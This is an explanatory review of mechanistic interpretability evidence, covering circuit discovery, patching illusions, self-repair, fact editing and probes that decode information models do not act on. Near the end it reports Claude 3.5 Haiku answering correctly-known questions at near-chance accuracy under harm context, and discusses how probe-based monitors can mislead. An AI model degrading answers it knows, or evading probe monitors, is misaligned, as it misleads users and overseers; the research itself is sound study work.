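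To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own condition. Connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The researchers also patched internal states from one band's prompts into another's. In those larger models, this carried over the copied token at least 94% of the time and worked about as well between bands as within them. They call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look specialized but there is no reliable evidence that they compute different things.

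To check that the tests could detect real specialization, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule required copying a token from the prompt, and the other required answering from a memorized table. In six of the trained models, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorized answers on MLP blocks. ACDC circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on the same rule, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is a useful control, but real differences inside a language model may be much less clear-cut than the split between attention heads and MLP blocks.

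The copying circuits are interchangeable mainly in their average performance. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer token-frequency bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The common-token circuits are smaller, so they may be missing some useful connections. In models above 70 million parameters, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts, so they made different predictions on the rest. Token frequency did not explain these disagreements.

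Finding many circuits also doesn't prove that the model has many independent routes to the answer. ACDC removes connections one at a time, and each removal affects the next measurement. When the model can do without any one of several connections, tiny differences in the data can decide which ones remain. The evidence from Makou and colleagues directly supports this explanation. It is also consistent with separate routes, but doesn't show that they exist. Self-repair, in which other components take over after an ablation, is more direct evidence about whether they do.

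Makou and colleagues also suggest why earlier work could have missed the problem. Many studies use source-level evaluation, which keeps all the outgoing connections of any component that contributes at least one connection to the circuit. If the search selected one of a head's hundred outgoing connections, the evaluation would also keep the other 99. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected connections. For the core common to all five conditions, source-level accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than edge-level accuracy. The gap was widest in the largest model, where the core was right only about 12% of the time at the edge level but about 97% at the source level. Source-level evaluation can therefore make a badly incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. The core was deliberately incomplete, whereas the full circuits in that model already scored about 88% at the edge level,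 so source-level evaluation could have raised their scores by at most about 12 points.

A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The circuits differed but mostly transferred across frequency bands. Only one of the five models showed a statistically significant advantage, of 1.9 percentage points, on the band where the search had found the circuit.

### When several circuits are harmless

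Finding several circuits may not matter if they all compute the same thing. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to help people predict or control a system. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Physicists can use whichever is more convenient.

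That works in physics because the two formulations agree everywhere. But researchers may have compared two circuits only on the prompts used to find them and some similar held-out ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. So the circuits must also agree on the inputs one cares about.

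Suppose two circuits both reproduce a model's refusals on a thousand harmful requests in English, but only one of them refuses the same requests in Welsh. Either circuit will probably predict the model's response to another English request of the same kind. The English requests cannot show which circuit the model follows in Welsh, and ten thousand more of them would not help. But the disagreement shows researchers what to test next. They can run the whole model on the Welsh requests and discard whichever circuit fails to match its responses.

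*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to check whether two models use the same algorithm without describing that algorithm. The method creates variants of each model by altering components that seem irrelevant to the task. If the two models share an algorithm, a model's internal representations should be no closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. A score near 1 means the comparison does not distinguish the models.

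They tested this on transformers they had programmed to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The score was high for models using the same algorithm and averaged 0.01 between models that sorted the list and models that counted. On IOI, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. For these language models, however, the researchers needed a published circuit to decide which components they could safely alter. The method can therefore support a claim that two models work alike, but it requires that someone has already found a circuit that is at least roughly right.

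### Patching the wrong direction

A similar problem arises when researchers patch a single direction in activation space and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the answer as expected even when the model does not store the relevant information along that direction. The hidden pathways discussed in the previous section are examples of this.

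A component with just two numbers, x and y, is enough to see how. Say x differs between prompts A and B but has no effect on the output, whereas y could change the output but is 0 on both prompts:

activation on A = (1, 0)

activation on B = (−1, 0)

Replacing B's whole activation with A's has no effect, because y remains 0. But suppose a researcher patches only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The projection onto v is 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, so the patch adds the difference, √2, times v:

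(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

Because x varies between the prompts, the patch changes y to 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and this changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call y a dormant direction and x a causally disconnected one.

They found a real example in the IOI task using distributed alignment search, a method that uses gradient descent to look for directions that have a chosen effect when patched. The search returned a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, yet that layer contributes almost nothing to the published circuit. They also used the method to find a direction in the residual stream that does encode name position, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They object to treating a successful patch as sufficient evidence, not to using the method.

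The same effect may explain why small, targeted changes to a language model's weights can alter its answer to a factual question, even when the changes are made in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't establish where the fact was stored.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The same arithmetic would also hold if the component really represented the information along two directions whose effects normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but implausible as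 a general account, because it would require such a pair of directions in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate.

Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is about what an explanation is for, since Wu and colleagues also argue that the directions their method finds remain useful for prediction and control. That seems right for steering, which only requires the intervention to work. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to monitor a model. In the toy example, a reading along v would vary with x, even though x has no effect on the model's answer.

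### One circuit, many tasks

Li and Subramani examined the reverse problem, whether a circuit is specific to its task. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, easy science questions, and hard science questions. The five main models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had two to four billion parameters. For each task, the researchers scored the model's components separately on each of 1,000 examples, using two fast approximations to patching, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). The top 10% of components formed the circuit for that example, and the components that appeared in at least half of the example circuits formed the circuit for the task.

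Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, median consistency was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP, so the same components recurred.

Specificity is how much more a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. Write Δ(A, B) for the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating task B's circuit. The specificity gap is then

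Δ(A, A) − the average of Δ(A, B) over the other five tasks

Ablating the circuit for one task, such as Boolean logic, harmed another task, such as addition, almost as much as ablating that second task's own circuit. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP.

Most of these circuits had passed the usual comparison with a random set of components. They do contain important components, but those components are important for nearly everything the model does. Comparing a circuit with another task's circuit can show this, unlike comparing it with a random set. However, if ablating either circuit leaves the model almost unable to answer, the effects will look alike even if the circuits differ in subtler ways.

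| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of individual MLP neurons showed the opposite pattern. Ablating them hurt their own task much more than the others, except on IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. But very few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. In one Gemma model, Li and Subramani also built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, and these behaved much like the neuron circuits. What a circuit can show therefore depends heavily on the size of its parts.

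The discovery method also affects which circuit is found. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. For these circuits, you could predict the contents better from the method than from the task.

Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP blocks. They made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, and the circuit for each example contains about 23 components. If nearly all of those are MLP blocks, the circuits for any two tasks must overlap. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, which seemed to have general-purpose roles.

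Li and Subramani consider the possibility that this reuse helps the model to generalize, since a component that retrieves information from a prompt would be useful in many tasks. If so, the circuit diagrams may be accurate, but a shared component would be a poor warning sign of any one behaviour, because it would be active during many others. Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to interventions on directions in activation space, which leave most of each component's activity unchanged.

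### Stating what the evidence assumes

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that papers making causal claims disclose the assumptions that connect their measurements to the claimed mechanism. They summarize the problem as "Validation is not identification." A good faithfulness score shows that a circuit passed a test, but concluding that this circuit is the mechanism requires further assumptions.

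Under their proposal, researchers would state whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For the IOI circuit, the proposal lists three assumptions: the circuit includes every route to the answer, patching does not activate a parallel route, and the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. The first would have been awkward for Wang and colleagues to state, because they had not worked out what the MLP blocks contribute.

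Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found none with a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They then had two people code another 30 papers and again found none, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so the second result is weak evidence about the main texts. The case for disclosing assumptions doesn't depend on these counts, and listing them takes little effort. The main weakness of such a list, which Lin and Liu acknowledge, is that authors could turn it into boilerplate.

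*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a more statistical approach. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently meaningful brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper describes a similar result in a language model with random weights, where a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews with better-than-trivial accuracy. The model had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still varied with the words in each review, and the probe could learn from that variation.

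*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on networks with the same architecture and random weights. If the trained model's result beats the results from all 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Researchers can also randomize a single block or shuffle the labels, which takes less compute and tests a narrower alternative.

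A random-network control can expose a method that finds explanations everywhere, but it cannot choose between two circuits in the same trained model. For this, the paper treats an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions about the full one, including questions about interventions. Its error is

L(e) = the average, over the chosen questions, of the difference between the full model's answer and e's answer

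The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore. Researchers must therefore specify which questions they are asking, which candidates they allow and how they measure error. When some candidates fit perfectly, adding more varied interventions can reduce the number that do, but removing questions cannot. If several candidates remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of letting the search algorithm pick one.

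## Can the behaviour continue without the circuit?

Even when the evidence singles out a circuit, other parts of the model may be able to produce the same behaviour. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small. The average logit difference on IOI fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, although removing these heads would be expected to ruin the model's performance. The eight backup name movers made up much of the loss, as their direct contribution roughly tripled from 0.57 to 1.68.

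When an experimenter replaces an attention head's useful output with something useless, later heads and MLP blocks receive a different residual stream, so they compute different outputs. If those outputs favour the original answer more than before, the model can still give that answer, an effect researchers call self-repair.

### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a head is the change in the answer's logit when a researcher ablates the head and holds every other component's output fixed. The total effect is the change when all the later components can respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an example with a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.2. If the correct token's logit starts at 15, the runs look like this:

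| Run | Logit of the correct token |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 15.0 |
| Head ablated, everything else held fixed | 14.5 |
| Head ablated, later components free to respond | 14.8 |

Self-repair is the difference between the last two rows, 0.3. An ordinary ablation experiment measures only the total effect, so it would understate this head's direct contribution by more than half.

The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. Heads in early layers often have almost no direct effect because they work by supplying information to later components, but ablating them can still do a lot of damage.

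Ablating a component may therefore have little effect because the component is idle, because a later component routinely cancels its output, or because another component replaces that output once it is gone. The ablation result looks the same in all three cases, so a small effect does not show that the component is idle. In the third case, the component was helping to produce the answer before it was removed.

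### From one task to ordinary text

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 factual prompts. They expected ablating a layer to do at least as much damage as removing its direct effect alone, since ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it did less. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers called this self-repair the Hydra effect.

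They also found that late MLP blocks usually lower the score of the model's top answer, but lower it less after an ablation. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

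Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B. Models of several families and sizes showed self-repair when many of the heads in later layers were ablated. The repair was usually incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

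Anti-erasure is one of two mechanisms, besides backup heads, found to compensate for an ablated head. Suppose a head adds x to the correct token's logit and a later neuron, reacting to the head, subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but which neurons were involved varied between prompts.

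The other mechanism is normalisation. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components contribute more to the logits. In the example above, a divisor about 2% smaller would add roughly 0.3 to a logit of 15, enough to explain all of the self-repair without another component taking over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation accounts for up to 30% of self-repair on average, and they suspect that other cases may also be side effects of putting the model into an unnatural state.

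### Spare parts or counterweights

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They asked four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers adjusted the signal in these core neurons gradually instead of deleting it, and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed at each setting. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

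contribution = own + γλ

The component's contribution is own + γλ, where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, γ is a fixed slope, and λ is the strength of the core signal. λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. If own is 1 and γ is −1.5, the contribution is −0.5 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is absent. An ablation experiment would seem to show the component switching on to compensate for the loss, but the same formula describes its contribution before and after the ablation.

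Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions downstream of the core. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They call the directions with negative slopes counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response where they checked it. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

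This is consistent with the backup name movers contributing 0.57 before any ablation, because a component with a negative slope can still help in the intact model. The evidence for the other four models comes from one true/false task, with the answer read at a single token.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses the previous layer's. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the missing direction. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

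The distinction makes little immediate difference to someone who has just removed a circuit, since the behaviour survives either way. It matters more for prediction, because a fixed slope can be estimated without deleting anything. Ahmad and colleagues found that they could roughly predict which slopes would be large from the model's weights alone.

### Less repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared self-repair on IOI across six Pythia models. They removed about the same amount of direct contribution from each model, then repeated the experiment while freezing the heads that normally compensate. Like the negative name movers, the suppression heads in the last column push against the correct name.

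| Model | Direct contribution removed | Logit difference lost | Lost with backups frozen | Lost with backups and suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

After the ablation, the 410M model's logit difference was slightly higher than before, while the 12B model's fell by about two thirds of the amount the researchers removed. Suppression explains much of this gap. It lowers the logit difference by about 1.1 in the intact 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model, so an ablation can release more suppression in the smaller model.

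Ablation may therefore underestimate important heads by less in larger models, at least on this task. But the 12B model still has backups. Freezing them caused a further loss of 0.30, and it took 34 heads to account for most of the backup response, compared with one in the 1B model. A backup spread over that many heads would be harder to find and remove. The scaling trend also held in OPT, another older model family, but it may not continue in today's largest models.

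### Exposing the backups

Rushing and Nanda offer a reasonable defence of circuit analysis, pointing out that finding a circuit only requires separating important components from unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, and self-repair is usually partial, so it will seldom hide a major component completely. They accept that repair can be complete on a narrow set of prompts, and that borderline components may be misclassified.

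Researchers can also ablate the backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the backup name movers together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each group separately. To find backups that nobody has catalogued, they score each remaining head u after removing a known set S:

growth = (effect of ablating u with S removed) − (effect of ablating u with S present)

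A backup's effect grows substantially when S is removed, while an irrelevant head has little effect with or without S. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of the intact model, however careful, can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

On IOI, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score they computed from the intact model. The 94% fell to about 40% when they removed other sets of three heads, even though removing them did similar damage, so the result depends on removing the right heads. They also tried the method on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in eight models from six other architecture families. The heads it chose completed the circuit better than random heads in all eight models, but better than each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

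The method requires removing a known mechanism first, and it finds only backups that respond on the tested prompts. It would miss the second route in the toy refusal model because no discovery prompt activates that route.

Removing the circuit researchers found doesn't show that the behaviour is gone. They also have to test the altered model, and if the behaviour doesn't appear, that result covers only the kinds of prompt they tried.

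### Induction heads and learning from examples

Sometimes a mechanism contributes less to a behaviour than its discoverers thought. Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed induction heads as the main source of in-context learning. In small models, these heads appeared during training just as in-context learning improved, and removing them made it worse. The paper also warned that the effect of ablating several heads is not the sum of their separate contributions.

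Copying alone cannot explain every case. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a prompt that pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ends with Egypt. The answer, Cairo, does not appear in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Adding those outputs to a model's activations can make it perform the task without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt ablated up to 20% of the heads in 12 models and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, especially in the larger models.

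Removing induction heads did some damage too, but the two groups are hard to separate because heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other. So Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

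The earlier work also used a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads matter more than function-vector heads for that measure in most of the models. The 2022 result can therefore hold for its own measure, but extending it to learning from examples looks wrong for all but the smallest models.

Self-repair casts some doubt on this revision. Removing induction heads may have had a small effect because other heads compensated, perhaps the function-vector heads that the experiment deliberately spared. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads don't undergo much self-repair, which makes this less likely, but they call their evidence anecdotal. The 12 models also all date from 2023 or earlier, so newer models may rely on the two kinds of head differently.

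### Locating a fact and editing it

If a model stores a fact in one place, that should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris", restores the clean activations in a few layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. They then used ROME, an editing method, to change the weights of one MLP block so that the model would give a false answer.

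The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME averaged at least 96% of the maximum possible change at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation between layers for tracing to predict. This is itself a problem for localisation, because an edit can override a fact from many layers where tracing does not find it.

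Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. Tracing results were clearly related to an edit's success only when they designed the edit to mimic tracing, by training the model to recover the true answer from a noisy prompt. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing results did.

Newer results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that write by filling in masked tokens. Tracing and editing success correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers. These correlations are across layers, whereas the earlier −0.13 is across facts at a single layer. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), choosing layers in Gemma 3 by causal tracing instead of always editing the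 last three raised one measure of generalisation from 70.9 to 75.0. It barely changed three other measures and lowered another from 19.8 to 17.4.

Localisation can still make an edit more efficient. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used human corrections to fine-tune AI agents. In a Qwen model, training only the located layers did nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning, with 3.3 million trainable parameters instead of 15 million and less damage to the model's existing abilities. But the paper tested two rules for predicting when local editing would help in other model families, and both failed.

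The location of a single fact may change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", and to layers 12 and 20 with two rewordings. These are only three prompts, but anyone using them to choose a single layer to edit would choose a different layer for each.

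## Can the mechanism be present without the behaviour?

A mechanism can be intact, and even active, while the model does something else. In the toy refusal model, this happens when g overrides the located circuit h. This is the reverse of self-repair, where a behaviour continues after its circuit is gone.

Calling information "active" can mean three different things, which people often conflate. Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations. It is used if changing it changes the logits, and it is decisive on a particular input if changing it would change what the model does on that input. In the toy model, h is all three on the discovery prompts. When the override is on, h is still decodable, and it is still used, since ablating it lowers the sum from 0 to −1. But it is not decisive, because the model complies whether or not h is ablated.

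Activity alone is weak evidence of a feature's effect. One reason, given in Anthropic's online interpretability journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, is that two features can both be active on a prompt but feed into entirely different later features, so that only one of them affects the output.

### Hazards that a probe found and the model missed

A medical experiment shows how large the gap can be between the information that can be decoded from a model and the information that determines its output. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 patient messages and case descriptions and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Physicians had judged that 144 contained such a hazard, for example a dangerous drug interaction or a child's overdose, and that the other 256 did not.

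Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. Yet a logistic-regression probe on the same model's activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case, so random guessing would give 50%. Basu and colleagues call this difference of 53 percentage points a knowledge-action gap.

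They then tried to close the gap with four interpretability methods. The table gives the best setting for each, along with one control:

| Intervention | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting hazard concepts | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Control: overwriting random concepts | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising 20 hazard features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
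| Activation patching, layer 22 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering, layer 23 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The model Steerling-8B is designed to route part of its computation through 33,732 named concepts, which a user can overwrite. Oddly, the best setting turned the hazard concepts off, and turning off random concepts worked about as well. Nearly all the concept activations were already close to zero, so this part of the model may contribute little to its answers.

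The zeros in the third row come from an experiment with a sparse autoencoder, which yielded 3,695 features associated with hazards. Raising the top 20 to the levels typical of detected hazards changed no classifications. Basu and colleagues infer that later layers compensated, much as in self-repair. But raising random features changed nothing either, so the experiment can't distinguish compensation from an intervention too weak to have an effect. The autoencoder was also rough, trained on only 62,662 tokens and with 1,455 features active on a typical token.

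The last two methods are nearly the same operation, applied one layer apart. Both add a direction to the residual stream, which is the average activation on detected hazards minus the average on missed ones. At the lowest strength for which the paper gives counts, neither produced a net gain, and a random direction at layer 23 did no worse. The best result, correcting 24% of the misses, came at the highest strength tested, and the gain was still rising with strength. There was no random control at that strength, but at half that strength a random direction did more harm than good. The comparison also covers only hazard cases, so it doesn't show whether stronger steering raised false alarms on benign cases.

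### How much of the gap is real?

The 53-point difference comes from subtracting a sensitivity of 45.1% from an AUROC of 98.2%, but these are different quantities. AUROC measures how well the scores rank hazards above benign cases at any threshold, while sensitivity is the share of hazards flagged, which depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Suppose two hazards score 0.3 and 0.4 and two benign cases score 0.1 and 0.2. The AUROC is 100% because both hazards score higher than both benign cases, but with a threshold of 0.5, the sensitivity is zero.

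Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.3% of the cases correctly, while Qwen classified 70.3% correctly, detecting 65 hazards and dismissing 216 benign cases. The probe was therefore 26 points more accurate, but it had the advantage of training on the physicians' labels.

Some of the remaining difference comes from how the researchers scored the model's replies. Their search for phrases such as "call your doctor" missed replies like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 105 (72.9%). If it kept the original detections, about half of the 79 hazards first counted as missed were not misses. The steering direction, which was meant to separate seeing a hazard from overlooking it, would then partly separate two ways of phrasing advice.

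It is also unclear what the probe had learned. Its AUROC was 96% at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that the wording of a message is enough to classify most cases. The wording may also reveal where a case came from. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, whereas 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source would score an AUROC of about 83%. The paper reports no check for this.

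None of this removes the gap. Even with the refined search, Qwen failed to recommend urgent action for 39 hazards, and its activations probably did contain information that would have helped. But the evidence does not establish that the model knew about the hazards and did not act. Basu and colleagues also suggest running the probe as a separate monitor that refers cases to a human. This is a more modest proposal than getting the model to correct itself, because it only requires the information to be decodable. The probe would still have to work when hazardous and benign messages come from the same source.

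### Information a model has but plays badly

A trained probe can find information that the model never uses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) partly answers this objection in a study of language models playing games with hidden information.

In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose action A or B in every round. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from past rounds. Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate this probability from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B at the moment each model chose. They then worked out which action would have the highest payoff if the probe's estimate were correct.

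For example, suppose the probe indicates that the opponent plays A 80% of the time. If the model's action A pays 2 against A and 6 against B, and its action B pays 5 against A and 1 against B, then:

expected payoff of A = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8

expected payoff of B = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2

The model should play B. Choosing actions this way would have beaten the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true strategy.

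This calculation needs no steering or ablation, so it doesn't depend on whether the model uses the probe's direction. When the model chose an action, its activations contained enough information for it to play better than it did. Replacing the model's mixture of actions with its most probable action did not change this conclusion.

A second version of the objection is that the probe, rather than the model, infers the hidden variables. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw information in the prompt. For some variables, such as the game's equilibrium, that predictor was close to chance while the probe did well, so the model must have computed something useful. But the predictor did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, the variable behind the 95% figure, because that strategy is roughly how often the opponent has played each action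 so far. The result is therefore better evidence that the model failed to use information in the prompt than that it had already inferred the opponent's strategy and didn't act on it.

Steering partly tests whether the models use the decoded information. In the simple game, pushing the activations towards a different opponent strategy moved the models' play closer to the expected response in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, the figure for gpt-oss was about 50%. So the direction has some influence on play in the simple game, but is far from determining it.

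At least one competing influence, a bias towards the label A, has nothing to do with strategy. The models often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower and more variable probability when it was labelled B. Permuting the labels showed that the models preferred the letter A rather than the first option listed. Writing the decoded strategy into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently improve the payoffs.

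The gap between a model's estimates and its moves may shrink as models improve. OpenAI does not expose GPT-5.4 mini's activations, but researchers can compare the model's stated estimates with its moves. The gap largely closed in games with two actions, but reopened when the researchers added a third.

### Harm pressure

The triage and game experiments show that something stopped the information from guiding the behaviour, but they mostly don't identify what it was. A study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did identify what overrode the information.

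Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user intended to use the answer to do harm. They call this effect harm pressure.

The first question was whether the harmful context had changed which answer the model represented as true. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that become active on the tokens of a correct answer. In the harmful context, these features were weaker overall but still favoured the right option in about 93% of cases. Someone who monitored only these features would have expected the model to do almost as well as before.

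When a model answers a multiple-choice question, certain attention heads normally carry the correct answer forward. How much a head attends to an earlier token depends on how well a query from the current position matches a key at that token. In these heads, the query for an answer matches the "correct answer" features, so the heads attend to the right option and the model outputs its letter.

Goel and colleagues found that the heads themselves had stopped attending reliably to the correct option, which ruled out the possibility that the heads still worked and a later component flipped their choice. The interference came from a "refuse and redirect" feature, which is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature, on the query side, interacts with "harm detection" features on the key side and lowers the attention score. The interaction was 3.4 standard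 deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features, so the usual signal for the right answer was still present but competed with a second signal.

Suppressing this one refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which is good evidence that the interference takes place there. (This 93% is separate from the earlier one, and the post does not say whether the same questions account for both.)

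An accuracy of 48.1% on a two-option test is close to what guessing would give. A model that reliably hid the correct answer would score near zero, since it could always choose the other option. The score fits the researchers' description of muddled attention, in which the two options receive similar weight. However, the average could be the same if the model always flipped its answer on some questions and never did on others.

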